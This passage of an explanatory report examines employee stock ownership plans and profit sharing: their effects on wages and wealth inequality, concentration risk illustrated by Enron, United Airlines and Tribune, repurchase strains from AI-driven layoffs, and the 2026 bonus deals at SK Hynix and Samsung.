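Women and minorities are also underrepresented in ESOPs. In Blasi and Kruse's preliminary figures, women are 50.5% of the US population but 34.4% of ESOP employees. Latinos are 18.9% of the population and 13.6% of ESOP employees, and Black Americans are 13.6% of the population and 11.2% of ESOP employees. The workforce would be a better benchmark than the population, but women would still be underrepresented. ESOPs are concentrated in industries such as manufacturing and construction that employ fewer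 women.

Those who do get in may still gain more than others, relative to what they had. A Rutgers study found that ESOPs significantly improved Black workers' wealth. But according to the ESOP Association's *ESOPs Address Wealth Inequality, New Study Finds*, the study interviewed nearly 200 employees at 21 companies, too few to say how typical they were. Rutgers' *How Does Employee Ownership Close Wealth Gaps?* warns that plans can reproduce inequality inside a company. If women and minorities hold the lower-paid jobs or leave sooner, a formula based on pay and length of service gives them less stock.

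### Do workers pay for the stock with lower wages?

None of this wealth is a gain if workers would otherwise have received the same amount in cash, as the standard theory of competitive labor markets predicts. If a job pays $60,000 elsewhere, an ESOP company that adds $10,000 of stock a year should be able to fill it for about $50,000 in cash.

Employee ownership does sometimes come with lower wages. Buchele and colleagues mention unions in airlines and trucking that accepted large wage cuts in return for stock when deregulation threatened their employers, and technology startups that recruited people with options and below-market salaries. They also cite a study by Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi in which members of Italian cooperatives earned 15–16% less than similar workers at conventional companies. Kim and Ouimet's cash-poor companies set up large plans to save on wages.

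On average, though, American employee-owners don't seem to have lower wages. *Do ESOPs Substitute for Cash Compensation?* (Mazewski, 2024) estimates that ESOP participants earned 5–20% more than workers with similar education, industry, tenure and company size. The data came from seven waves, from 2008 to 2020, of the Health and Retirement Study, a large federally supported survey of Americans over 50. Because the survey follows the same people over time, Mazewski could also account for lasting differences between individuals and between jobs that it doesn't measure directly.

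A wage premium of up to 20% is suspiciously large, and selection could explain it. Suppose an ESOP company hires an unusually good technician who could earn $80,000 elsewhere, and pays $70,000 plus stock. If technicians with the same education and experience earn $65,000 on average, this technician appears to earn a $5,000 premium, despite having given up $10,000 in wages. Mazewski acknowledges this possibility. ESOPs also made up only 1.3% of the plans people reported, probably because many participants didn't realize their plan was an ESOP. Those who did may be better informed about money and better paid.

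Evidence from before and after adoption is more useful. Buchele and colleagues cite a study of 490 companies that gave options to most of their employees. These companies paid 8% more than other listed companies in the mid-1980s, when most of them introduced the options, and still paid 8% more a decade later. So they were high-paying companies to begin with, which is selection, but their wages didn't fall relative to other listed companies afterward.

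Buchele and colleagues also asked workers how their pay compared with that of similar workers elsewhere. At the 14 companies, 39.5% of owners and 38.5% of non-owners thought their base pay was below the market. They then tested whether people whose stock was growing quickly relative to their salary had lower pay. In 12 of 14 tests their pay was higher, though only six of those results were statistically significant. These tests may be weak evidence, because a company that gives its most valued engineers both the highest salaries and the most stock would produce the same pattern even if it paid everyone a little below the market.

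The results were similar for non-managers alone and for the five lowest-paying companies, so there is no sign that lower-paid workers give up pay for their stock. In France, too, base pay seemed to fall only for managers and engineers. There is less evidence by race and sex. Mazewski controls for both but gives no separate estimates, so some groups could be giving up pay for their stock while others aren't.

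The ESOP industry has paid for part of this research. Trade groups helped fund the ownership questions in the General Social Survey. Employee-Owned S Corporations of America's *Jared Bernstein Finds Employee Stock Ownership Plans Reduce Inequality* summarizes another report, commissioned by the group itself, which found that workers did not give up wages for stock. Still, Kim and Ouimet's findings are similar, and Ouimet writes for the Kenan Institute that companies with employee ownership do not pay lower wages.

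She adds that somebody must bear the cost, because a company could have sold the stock and given workers the cash. In her view, workers are better off only if employee ownership makes the company more productive and they get some of the gain. That condition seems a little too strict, since the French mandate raised workers' pay without any measurable productivity gain, at the expense of owners and taxpayers, and American ESOPs get large tax breaks.

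### Other pensions and savings

Employers could also recover the cost by cutting other retirement benefits, but the comparisons favor ESOPs here too. According to Blasi and Kruse, 46% of ESOP employees also have a traditional pension, compared with 29% of other employees, and 62% of ESOP companies have a separate, diversified 401(k) plan. A study of S corporations, summarized by NCEO, found that ESOP participants had retirement balances $67,000 higher than a comparison group. Employers had made 94% of the contributions, compared with 31% in ordinary 401(k) plans. As with productivity, the reason may be that companies with ESOPs are better employers to begin with. The 38% of ESOP companies without a separate 401(k) leave their workers heavily dependent on one stock.

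Workers might offset some of the gain by saving less elsewhere. Buchele and colleagues found little of this. Each additional dollar of company stock was associated with 94 cents of additional wealth across the 14 companies, and with 80 cents at the nine ESOP companies. These are correlations, and some clearly reflect the effect of wealth on stock ownership. For stock bought through purchase plans, the figure was well above a dollar, most likely because richer people buy more stock.

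The gains seem to last into retirement. ESOP participants had about double the retirement wealth of otherwise similar people, and that wealth was somewhat more equally distributed, according to the Employee Ownership Foundation's *ESOPs and Retiree Wealth*, which summarizes another of Mazewski's studies. These findings are, in the study's words, "not evidence of cause and effect per se".

Making workers richer does not necessarily make wealth more equal, however. At the nine ESOP companies, the richest tenth of employees' households held 61.0% of all wealth without company stock and 58.5% with it. Across all 14 companies, including company stock lowered the share only from 57.0% to 56.3%, because everyone's wealth had grown by a similar percentage. Buchele and colleagues then calculated the effect of giving every employee in their data stock worth 10% of a year's pay. The top tenth's share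 would fall from 56.3% to 55.7%. Giving everyone the same amount, $5,989, would lower it only to 55.5%. Grants this small make almost no difference to the distribution of wealth, even when they are divided equally.

### If every company were 30% employee-owned

Dudley and Rouen (2021) considered a much larger amount in *The Big Benefits of Employee Ownership*. They used the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which measures household wealth, to calculate what would happen if employees came to own 30% of every American business overnight through ESOPs. Certified EO, which Dudley runs, uses 30% as its threshold for certifying a business as employee-owned.

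Company ownership is extremely unequal to begin with. The richest 1% of households had an average of $28.4 million in assets, including $10.8 million in private companies and at least $5.1 million in listed ones. Households in the bottom half had an average of $825 in private companies and $522 in listed ones. Taking 30% of every owner's company holdings therefore costs a household in the bottom half about $400 and one in the top 1% almost $5 million.

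| Group | Before | After the 30% transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half's share of all wealth | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Median wealth of Black households | $24,000 | $106,000 |
| Median wealth of people without a high school diploma | $21,000 | $84,000 |
| Wealth of the 90th to 99th percentiles | | 1% lower |
| Wealth of the top 1% | | 14% lower |

Every group below the 90th percentile gains. With a 10% transfer, the bottom half's share would still more than double. *Employee Ownership and Wealth Inequality*, the working paper behind the article, describes the simulation as covering "all private firms". That must mean the private sector, including listed companies, because the top 1% would lose only about 11% of their assets if they lost 30% of their closely held businesses alone.

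The simulation calculates the effect of a transfer of shares, which shows how concentrated business ownership is. It does not forecast what employee ownership plans would do, because nobody in it pays for the shares. In an ordinary leveraged ESOP, the owner receives full payment for the stock, and the workers gain wealth only gradually, as the company repays the loan. For wealth to move immediately, existing owners would have to give up part of their ownership without compensation, for example if a law made a company with 70 shares issue 30 new ones to its staff.

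The simulation holds the value of every business constant, but owners who expected such a law would react. If they invested less, as companies seem to have done under Peru's profit-sharing law, there would be less to share.

Wages would also have to stay fixed. Certified EO's *We Must Build an Employee-Owned Economy* estimates that the bottom half would gain roughly $81,000 on average if every company became employee-owned, which would bring in about $4,050 a year at a 5% return. If an employer gradually let annual wages fall $4,050 below what they would otherwise have been, that would cancel the extra income for as long as the worker stayed. The evidence on wage substitution suggests that most employers who chose to have a plan don't do this, but employers who had just lost 30% of their company might behave differently.

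The biggest uncertainty is who would get the shares. A real ESOP gives stock only to the company's own employees. Imagine an economy with five households and two businesses, an AI company worth $800,000 and a restaurant worth $200,000. Employees get 30% of each, or $300,000 altogether:

| Household | If everyone got an equal part | If each company's stock went to its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's only employee | $60,000 | $240,000 |
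| First restaurant worker | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Second restaurant worker | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Public school teacher | $60,000 | $0 |
| Unemployed clerk | $60,000 | $0 |

The old owners lose the same amount either way. In the right-hand column, four fifths of that amount goes to one person, and the clerk whose job the AI company's software took over gets nothing. Teachers, civil servants, carers and retirees would also get nothing, unless someone else in the household worked for a company. The result moves further from the left-hand column as a company becomes more valuable and employs fewer people.

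An overnight snapshot also can't show who will own the stock later. When workers in a private ESOP company retire, the company buys back their shares and can pass them on to newer employees. If the company has replaced the retirees with AI, fewer employees will own the same 30%.

### Freeman's 5 percent

Freeman used existing plans to estimate how much wider sharing would add to people's income. The median employee-owner's stock was worth 23% of salary, so if it grew by 5% a year, it would add about 1% to income. Profit sharing and gain sharing added another 4–5% for the median worker who received them. He concluded that extending such plans more widely "might add 5% or so to median income". Most of that would come from cash, and about a fifth from employee stock holdings of the usual size.

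He considered 5% a fine result if wages were rising, but far too little if machines took over a large part of the work. If output stayed the same, a fall in the labor share in the US nonfarm business sector from about 53% to a little over 50% would cut total pay by 5% and cancel the gain. AI would presumably raise output, which would reduce the loss, but the labor share could also fall much further.

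Freeman's 5% raise and Dudley and Rouen's quadrupling of wealth measure different things. Dudley and Rouen calculated wealth at one point in time, after a huge transfer from existing owners, while Freeman estimated yearly income under plans of roughly today's size. His estimate is based on a typical holding of $10,000, about an eighth of the $81,000 that Certified EO calculated.

The large transfer looks more modest as a share of income. For a household that earns $60,000, $4,050 a year is a raise of about 7%, not far from Freeman's figure. The bottom half's wealth quadruples mainly because those households start with so little.

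Unlike a fixed raise, a 30% stake grows with profits. For every $100 a year that AI moved from wages to profits, employees who owned 30% of every company would get $30 back as a group, though some of it would go to the many who had lost no wages. If AI doubled the value of every company, the household with $81,000 of stock would have $162,000. At 5%, that would bring in $8,100 a year, which would usefully supplement a $60,000 salary but fall far short of replacing it.

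## The risk of holding a job and savings in one company

A calculation that assumes AI doubles every company's value leaves out the differences between companies. A worker with $81,000 of stock in a single employer could end up with much more than the doubled value of $162,000, or with nothing. This is concentration risk, the danger of holding much of one's wealth in one company. It is worse for employees than for other investors because employees also depend on the company for their pay.

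### How diversification works

Investors commonly measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. A fund that holds the whole stock market might have a volatility of 16%, which means that its return is within 16 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. A single company's stock is more volatile, and 45% is a reasonable figure for illustration. Part of that volatility comes from the market as a whole, which affects the fund too. The rest comes from events at the company, such as a lost contract, and the effects of these events mostly cancel out in a fund with hundreds of companies.

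If a worker divides savings between employer stock and the fund, the variance, which is the square of the volatility, is:

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Here w is the part in employer stock, σ₁ is the volatility of that stock, σ₂ is the volatility of the fund, and ρ is the correlation between the two. With a tenth in employer stock and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is:

0.1² × 0.45² + 0.9² × 0.16² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.16 = 0.0292

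A small holding in a very risky stock adds only one percentage point of volatility, bringing the total to about 17%. With 60% in employer stock, volatility is about 31%.

The yearly cost of the extra risk is the additional return on all of a person's savings that would make up for it. A standard approximation of this cost is half the person's risk aversion multiplied by the extra variance. The table uses a risk aversion of 3, a moderate value, and assumes that the stock and the fund have the same average return.

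| Part of savings in employer stock | Volatility | Cost of the extra risk, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 17.1% | 0.5 |
| 15% | 18.0% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 30.7% | 10.3 |

The cost grows much faster than the share held in employer stock. Someone with 60% in employer stock holds six times as much as someone with 10%, but bears about 19 times the cost.

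These figures leave out the risk of losing the job. Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 and has saved $200,000 is laid off when the employer's stock falls by 80%. If all the savings were in a diversified fund that kept its value, they would replace more than three years of pay. With a tenth in employer stock, they would replace about three years; with 60%, less than 21 months; and with everything in employer stock, eight months. The savings shrink when the worker needs them most, so the portfolio's volatility alone understates the danger.

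### How much is prudent?

Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for the theory behind the variance formula, later applied that theory to employee ownership. In *Risk and Lack of Diversification under Employee Ownership and Shared Capitalism*, Blasi, Kruse and Markowitz (2010) conclude that workers can prudently hold about 10–15% of their assets in employer stock. They assume that the rest is properly diversified and that workers dislike risk about as much as earlier research suggests. In the table above, a holding of that size costs between half a point and one point a year, which a modest gain in pay or productivity could cover.

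The first assumption probably doesn't hold for many ESOP members. The average private-company ESOP account holds roughly $80,000 of employer stock. A worker would need total assets of about $530,000 to $800,000 for that to be 10–15% of them, but the median American family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022.

Meulbroek (2005), in *Company Stock in Pension Plans*, is much more critical of company stock. She compares a portfolio that includes it with an equally risky diversified portfolio, which has a higher expected return. By her estimate, company stock is worth 42% less than its market value to employees who hold a quarter of their assets in it. For someone with $100,000 in savings, $25,000 of company stock would be worth only $14,500 to them. She argues that even workers who enjoy risk should avoid employer stock, because they could borrow to buy more of a diversified fund.

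The two results conflict less than they seem to. A loss of 42% on a quarter of one's assets is a loss of about 10% of the total, and it would be smaller for someone with only a tenth in company stock. The more important difference is what the stock is compared with. Meulbroek compares it with a cash contribution of the same value, in which case the worker should always prefer cash. But an ESOP member whose employer would otherwise have contributed nothing still gains 58 cents for each dollar of stock. A worker who gave up more than 58 cents of wages for each dollar of stock would lose.

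Workers who choose their own investments don't generally follow either line of reasoning. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, compared companies by their stock returns over the previous ten years. (A 401(k) is the usual American retirement savings plan, in which workers put aside part of their pay.) Employees put about 40% of the contributions they controlled into company stock at the companies with the best returns, and about 10% at those with the worst. These choices did not predict the stock's later returns, so employees don't seem to have been using inside knowledge. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock*, found the same effect of past returns on new savings in data on 94,191 participants.

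Strong past returns are a poor reason for employees to buy more of their company's stock. Since 1926, the median US stock has trailed the market by 7.9% over ten-year periods, according to Petajisto (2023). Among stocks that had been in the top fifth over the previous five years, the median shortfall was 17.8%. A few stocks do well enough to pull up the average, but most workers will not be at one of those companies. Employees of a company whose shares have soared because of AI are likely to buy more, and they may typically do worse than if they had bought a fund.

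### Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is the best-known case of workers losing their savings along with their jobs. The main losses were in its 401(k) plan, although Enron also had an ESOP, which it closed to new participants in 1995.

Enron workers could put up to 15% of base pay into the company's retirement plan, and Enron generally added 50 cents per dollar on contributions of up to 6% of pay. Enron paid this match entirely in its own stock, which workers could not exchange for other investments until they were 50. At the end of 2000, Enron stock made up 62% of the plan's assets, according to *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell 2002), written for Congress's research service. Enron estimated that employees had bought 89% of that stock with their own savings and that the rest came from the match.

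Enron's share price fell from more than $80 in January 2001 to less than 70 cents a year later. A $100,000 account with the same proportion of Enron stock as the whole plan would have lost more than $61,000 on that stock. According to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, workers lost more than $1 billion in the 401(k). One worker who had saved for 22 years told the Taipei Times (2001) that his balance had dropped from $400,000 to about $35,000. Enron also locked everyone out of their accounts from October 26 to November 13 while it changed the plan's administrator, so workers couldn't sell their shares as the scandal unfolded.

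Going by the 89% estimate, Enron employees were free to sell most of their company stock except during the lockout, but they kept it. The usual account that Enron trapped its workers is therefore not the whole explanation. Employees may have taken the company's matching contributions in stock as a recommendation to hold it. Purcell cites research that workers put more of their own money into company stock when the employer matches in stock. Misleading accounts also hid Enron's financial condition from them.

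Enron's plan was extreme, but other companies' plans also held large shares of their own stock. Purcell lists Procter & Gamble's plan at 91.5% company stock and Coca-Cola's at 81.0%, and neither company failed. Workers at WorldCom, Global Crossing and Polaroid lost savings when their employers failed.

### United Airlines

In July 1994, United's employees received 55% of the airline's parent company in return for $4.9 billion in wage and benefit concessions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If United Succeeds, Others May Follow*. A Rutgers case study, *United Airlines* (1999), reports six-year pay cuts of roughly 12–15% for pilots and machinists and 8.25% for non-union staff. The Los Angeles Times' *United Pilots Near Vote on Buyout* (1994) gave a lower figure for machinists, 9.7% of salary. At a 12% cut, a pilot on $100,000 would have given up $72,000 over the six years. Flight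 attendants refused concessions and received no stock.

United's workers held their shares through an ESOP and had three seats on the board and six years of guaranteed employment. The stock rose from about $30 to more than $100 in 1997, then fell to about $3 by December 2002, when United went bankrupt, according to *United Is a Poor Model for Employee Ownership* in the Los Angeles Times. Shares that entered a worker's account at $30 and were held until then lost about 90% of their value. The job guarantee had expired in 2000, so it did not protect workers when United announced about 20,000 job cuts after the attacks of September 2001.

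Estimates of the total loss differ. A 2008 column in Time puts it at $3.3 billion, about two thirds of what employees had invested, but gives no source. The employees' lawsuit against the ESOP's trustee, State Street, alleged a loss of $2 billion. A federal appeals court ruled that State Street had not breached its duty by holding the stock as United headed for bankruptcy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Supreme Court Refuses United Airlines ESOP Appeals* (2007).

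State Street started selling in the fall of 2002, but a court order stopped it on December 9. United's lawyers argued that more sales could count as a change of control and cost the airline over $5 billion in future tax breaks, according to PLANSPONSOR's *UAL Stock Still "Grounded"*. The workers' need to sell therefore conflicted with their employer's need to keep the tax breaks. When the trustee sold enough shares in March 2003 to end the ESOP's special voting rights, the stock was worth a fraction of its 1994 value, FlightGlobal reported.

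Employee ownership probably didn't cause United's bankruptcy. NCEO's *United Airlines, ESOPs, and Employee Ownership* points out that nearly every other major airline was also losing money, and that pilots had won large raises at airlines without an ESOP. This is a fair defense of the ESOP's effect on management, but it makes the financial risk look worse, because an industry-wide shock took away jobs and savings together, and workers could not have prevented it by running the airline better.

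### Tribune

The newspaper and television company Tribune went bankrupt in December 2008 with about $13 billion of debt, a year after the investor Sam Zell took it private through an ESOP. The ESOP bought 8,928,571 shares at $28 each and paid with a $250 million promissory note to the company, repayable over 30 years, according to Tribune's filing with the SEC (2007).

Tribune's employees nominally owned the company but had invested very little in it. The company had previously matched up to 4% of pay in the 401(k) and added up to 5% more when profits allowed. It replaced this with an automatic 3% of pay in a separate pension and a promise of stock worth 5% of salary. NCEO's *Tribune Company Bankruptcy and the ESOP* (2008) says the deal used no existing employee savings and the ESOP wasn't due to put any stock into workers' accounts until 2009. NCEO believes the old profit-based payment would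 have been zero. If so, an employee earning $60,000 gave up at most about $600 a year in contributions and lost a promised $3,000 of stock. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Grave Dancer* reports that the company had announced up to 500 layoffs in February 2008.

The US government nevertheless considered the purchase imprudent. The company, the trustee and their insurers paid $32 million under a settlement described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department concludes settlement restoring $32 million to Tribune Co. employee* (2012). That was less than $2,500 for each of the 13,020 participants, before legal costs. The ESOP ended with the reorganization.

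### What protects workers

The contrast between United and Tribune supports the main defense of ESOPs, that workers lose less when they receive stock on top of their wages. NCEO says that only 1% of ESOPs require wage concessions, and American employee-owners don't seem to have lower pay on average. A worker who received $50,000 of stock without giving up any pay and saw it become worthless is no poorer than if the plan had never existed, though the worker may have turned down a better job because of the account.

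A second retirement plan helps more directly, and most ESOP companies have one. NCEO's article on Tribune claims that ESOP participants have as much in diversified investments as comparable workers. If so, the employer stock adds to ordinary savings rather than replacing them.

The second plan also has to be independent of the first, and Enron's was only partly independent. Its traditional pension held no company stock at the end of 2000 and was federally insured. But for service between 1987 and 1994, Enron subtracted the value of certain ESOP shares from the pension it owed, according to GAO's *Private Pensions* (2002). Enron fixed that value when workers received the shares or could first withdraw them, whichever came earlier. If a worker had earned a pension worth $50,000 and the shares were worth $40,000 on that date, the pension plan owed only $10,000. A worker who kept the shares until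 2002 lost nearly all of the other $40,000.

Lower layoff rates at employee-owned companies should also make it less likely that a worker loses job and savings together, though the evidence comes mostly from recessions.

#### The right to diversify

US law gives ESOP members the right to move part of their account out of employer stock only once they are 55 and have been in the plan for ten years, so a 45-year-old whose job AI threatens has no right to diversify. Eligible members can diversify up to a quarter of their stock in total during the first five years, and up to half in the sixth. A member who qualifies at 55 with $200,000 of stock at a constant price could move $50,000 by the age of 60 and another $50,000 a year later. The remaining $100,000 can stay in company stock until the member leaves.

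In 2006, after Enron, Congress made it easier for workers at listed companies to sell the company stock in their 401(k)s. They can now sell stock bought with their own contributions immediately, and stock that came from the employer after three years of service. A stand-alone ESOP, with no employee contributions or matching payments, is generally exempt. The law would have let Enron's workers sell their matched stock, but that was only about a ninth of their company stock in the plan, and they could already sell the rest.

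A stricter approach would cap the share of a worker's savings that can be in employer stock. Federal law already limits employer stock to 10% of assets in traditional pensions, where the employer bears the investment risk, but it generally sets no limit for 401(k) plans and ESOPs, where the worker bears it. In 2002, members of Congress proposed limits of 10% or 20% for 401(k) plans. A similar cap on ESOPs would prevent most workers from owning a substantial part of their company, because they don't have enough other savings. It would still allow the small plans that have the best evidence on productivity, but not the large ones that could transfer significant wealth.

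### When many workers leave at once

Workers at a private company can't sell their stock on an exchange, so the law requires the company to buy it back when they leave, at a price based on an independent appraisal. This repurchase obligation is manageable when workers retire at a steady rate, but AI could make many of them leave within a year or two.

A hypothetical company has 200 workers and an ESOP that owns all of its stock. The stock is worth $40 million, so the average account is $200,000. The business generates $4 million of spare cash a year. If eight people retire each year, buying their stock costs $1.6 million a year. If the company instead replaces 80 workers with AI, it owes them $16 million, or four years of spare cash. A layoff that large would normally vest everyone affected, so the company couldn't reduce the bill by keeping unvested stock.

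If a worker leaves before retirement age, the company can wait until the sixth plan year afterward to start paying, and it can usually spread the payments over five years. A worker laid off in 2027 might receive the first payment in 2033 and the last in 2037. With five equal installments and a constant share price, the company would pay $3.2 million a year, which it could just about afford. But the 80 workers would wait years for money they might need right away. Their savings would also still depend on how the company did, unless the plan had moved their accounts into other investments.

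Paying all the departing workers at once would shift risk to the people who stay. If the company borrowed the $16 million and retired the shares, the remaining stock would be worth $24 million, and the 120 remaining workers would still have $200,000 each. But a 10% fall in the value of the business, or $4 million, would reduce the value of their stock by about 17% instead of 10%.

Whether this becomes a crisis depends on why people leave. If the company saves $4.8 million in wages and spends $1.8 million on AI, its spare cash rises by $3 million a year, which nearly covers the installments. The danger is greater if the company lays people off because it has lost customers to AI, since it will run short of cash and lenders will have little reason to help. The next appraisal will lower the share price, which limits what the company owes by reducing what workers receive. Some workers might resign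 early to be paid at the higher price before that appraisal, although delayed payment weakens this incentive. A company that can't find the money may have to sell itself to an outside buyer, which would end employee ownership.

### Winners and losers from AI

AI could hurt one company and help another with identical financial accounts. For example, the first might lose work if it handles customer calls for other businesses and they start using AI for half of those calls. The second might make cooling equipment for data centers and increase its sales by 40%.

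| | Either company before | Call handler after | Equipment maker after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $60 million | $30 million | $84 million |
| Wages and other costs that follow sales | $45 million | $22.5 million | $63 million |
| Fixed costs, such as rent | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Profit | $6 million | −$1.5 million | $12 million |
| Employees | 500 | 250 | 700 |

Profit changes much more than sales because the fixed costs stay the same. Half of the call handler's workers lose their jobs and all of them may lose the value of their stock, while the equipment maker hires 200 people and doubles its profit. If investors paid ten times profit for each company, both would be worth $60 million at first. Afterward, the call handler would be worth little or nothing and the equipment maker would be worth $120 million. A person with equal amounts invested in both, as in a pooled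 fund, would have about as much as before without guessing which company would benefit from AI.

Predicting which companies will do well is hard even for people in the technology industry. Early in 2026, the broker Saxo (2026) cited a sell-off in large US software companies to warn investors about relying on single stocks. Software companies pay many employees partly in stock, so a sell-off reduces both those employees' savings and the value of pay they have yet to receive.

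If AI widens the gap between winning and losing companies, individual stocks will become more volatile and move less closely with the market. As a rough illustration, suppose the volatility of employer stock in the formula rises from 45% to 60% and its correlation with the market falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Portfolio volatility then rises from 31% to 38% for a worker with 60% of savings in employer stock, but stays at about 17% for a worker with 10%.

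## Profit sharing at AI chip makers: SK Hynix and Samsung

AI data centers need large amounts of fast memory, and two of the main suppliers are the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics. Each employs tens of thousands of people and has agreed to pay workers about a tenth of its chip profits for ten years. Samsung's operating profit for July to September 2026 was 107.4 trillion won ($80.4 billion), almost nine times as much as a year earlier, according to *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold to $22.5 bil* (Nam, 2026). About 99% of it came from the chip division.

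### What SK Hynix agreed

SK Hynix had put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool since 2021 but capped each worker's bonus at half a year's salary, The Asia Business Daily reported. In September 2025, the company and its unions abolished the cap. Workers were to get 80% of each bonus in the first year and 10% in each of the next two. Union delegates approved the deal with 95.4% of the vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*.

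SK Hynix reported an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won for 2025. The Investor put the bonus pool at about 4.5 trillion won, slightly less than 10% of that profit because the calculation excluded profit from Solidigm, a subsidiary. The company had about 34,500 employees, according to Financial News (2026), so the average bonus was about 130 million won, or $89,000. A worker with a salary of 100 million won received a bonus of 148 million won, almost three times the old maximum.

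Many news reports give a much higher figure, 700 million won per worker, which is a forecast for the next bonus. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) bases this forecast on an expected profit of 250 trillion won and about 35,000 employees.

### Cash or shares

In 2026, SK Hynix proposed paying up to 70% of the bonus in its own shares. The unions objected that this would make workers' pay depend on the stock price, which fell by almost half during the negotiations, from 2.919 million won on June 22 to 1.5 million on August 19. Shares worth 350 million won at the June price would have been worth about 180 million two months later. The price fell because of fears that spending on AI infrastructure was near its peak, and a drop in that spending could also threaten jobs at SK Hynix.

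A plan to pay 60% of bonuses in shares lost by 25 votes in a union vote. SK Hynix then offered half in cash and half in shares, with the option to take more in shares, and brought forward the deferred part of the previous year's bonus (Jie, 2026, *SK hynix revises bonus deal with more cash, greater choice*). In September, 57% of voters accepted. According to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, many of the other voters were angry that management had changed a ten-year promise of cash after one year, and some employees founded a new union in protest.

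### How Samsung's workers got a similar deal

Samsung's workers wanted bonuses like those at SK Hynix. Their union said that SK Hynix had paid bonuses more than three times as large as Samsung's, and that Samsung's memory chip workers were leaving for SK Hynix "in droves", as Reuters put it. The union demanded 15% of operating profit without a cap, while management offered 10% and wanted to keep its existing cap.

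About 48,000 Samsung union members planned to strike for 18 days from May 21, 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* reported that a strike could cost Samsung up to 100 trillion won. The government also wanted to prevent a strike because Samsung accounts for about a quarter of the country's exports. The labor minister mediated, and the two sides reached a deal about 90 minutes before the deadline. At a yearly profit of 300 trillion won, the new bonus would cost Samsung about 31.5 trillion, less than a third of the strike's highest estimated cost, although Samsung may have to pay the bonus every year for a decade.

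The main terms of the two agreements are now:

| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus pool | 10% of operating profit | 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit |
| Cap on the bonus | None | None |
| Form of payment | Half cash and half shares, or more in shares if the worker prefers | Shares |
| Minimum profit | None reported | 200 trillion won a year for 2026–2028, then 100 trillion for 2029–2035 |
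| Last year | 2034 | 2035 |

Some reports give Samsung's pool as about 12%, including a separate cash bonus. That bonus is still capped at half a year's salary and is worth about 1.5% of profit, according to B360 (2026).

Samsung's workers can sell a third of their shares immediately, but they have to hold another third for one year and the rest for two, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*. The bonus pool comes from profit, but the payment in shares makes workers shareholders, at least for a while.

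### How many people get the Samsung bonus

Published figures for the number of workers who benefit range from 28,000 to 260,000. The best figure is about 78,000. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) describes this as just over 60% of the workforce, which must mean the workforce in South Korea, because 78,000 is only 30% of Samsung's staff worldwide.

The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026) gives 28,000 as the size of the whole chip division. But it also forecasts a profit of 300 trillion won and a bonus of up to 600 million won each. A 31.5 trillion won pool divided among 28,000 people would come to more than 1.1 billion won each. Divided among 78,000, it would average about 400 million won, which is consistent with that maximum. The 28,000 figure may count only the memory business.

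The 260,000 figure is Samsung's worldwide headcount. *Stanford Social Innovation Review* used it in 2025 when citing a *Fortune* estimate that an earlier stock award to all staff could be worth $20,000 per employee. That award was separate from the 2026 chip bonus.

Samsung has not yet paid the new bonus, and its full-year profit is still unknown. Workers will receive the bonus only if the chip division earns more than 200 trillion won for the year. The division reported a profit of 106.5 trillion won for the third quarter alone, more than half that threshold. That quarter's profit would add about 11.2 trillion won to the bonus pool, or 143 million won ($107,000) for each of 78,000 workers.

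The bonus will also vary widely within the chip division. Forty percent of the pool goes to the division as a whole and 60% to its individual businesses according to their results. 박 reports that if Samsung made about 370 trillion won in 2026, a memory worker with a salary of a little over 80 million won would receive about 750 million before tax. Workers in chip design and in the foundry, which makes chips for other companies, would get about 240 million.

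Samsung's memory workers seem willing to share some of their bonuses. In October, 81% of voters in the company's main union backed a demand to reduce the penalty on loss-making chip businesses, according to *삼성전자 초기업노조, DS '적자 패널티' 개선안 가결⋯찬성률 81%* (황, 2026). Of the 33,256 people who voted, 13,517 worked in memory. Even if everyone else voted yes, at least 53% of these memory workers must have too, although the change could reduce their own bonuses. Samsung has not yet agreed to it.

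### Workers outside the Samsung deal

Samsung's phone and appliance workers get 6 million won of shares, about 1% of what a memory worker could expect when the two sides signed the deal. Union members approved the agreement with 73.7% of the vote, but Bloomingbit reports that support was 80.6% in the main union and only 21.1% in the second-largest. A smaller union of consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the vote. By early June, about 18,000 people had left the main union and it had lost its majority status, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

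In August, a union on the device side demanded the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each employee. Samsung defended the bonus gap by pointing to the divisions' different financial results (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). The results do differ enormously. The device division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter, partly because memory chip prices rose. To the extent that the device division buys memory from Samsung's own chip division, the same price increase raises chip workers' bonuses and hurts the device division's results. A profit share based on a single division therefore depends partly on how a company divides its profit internally.

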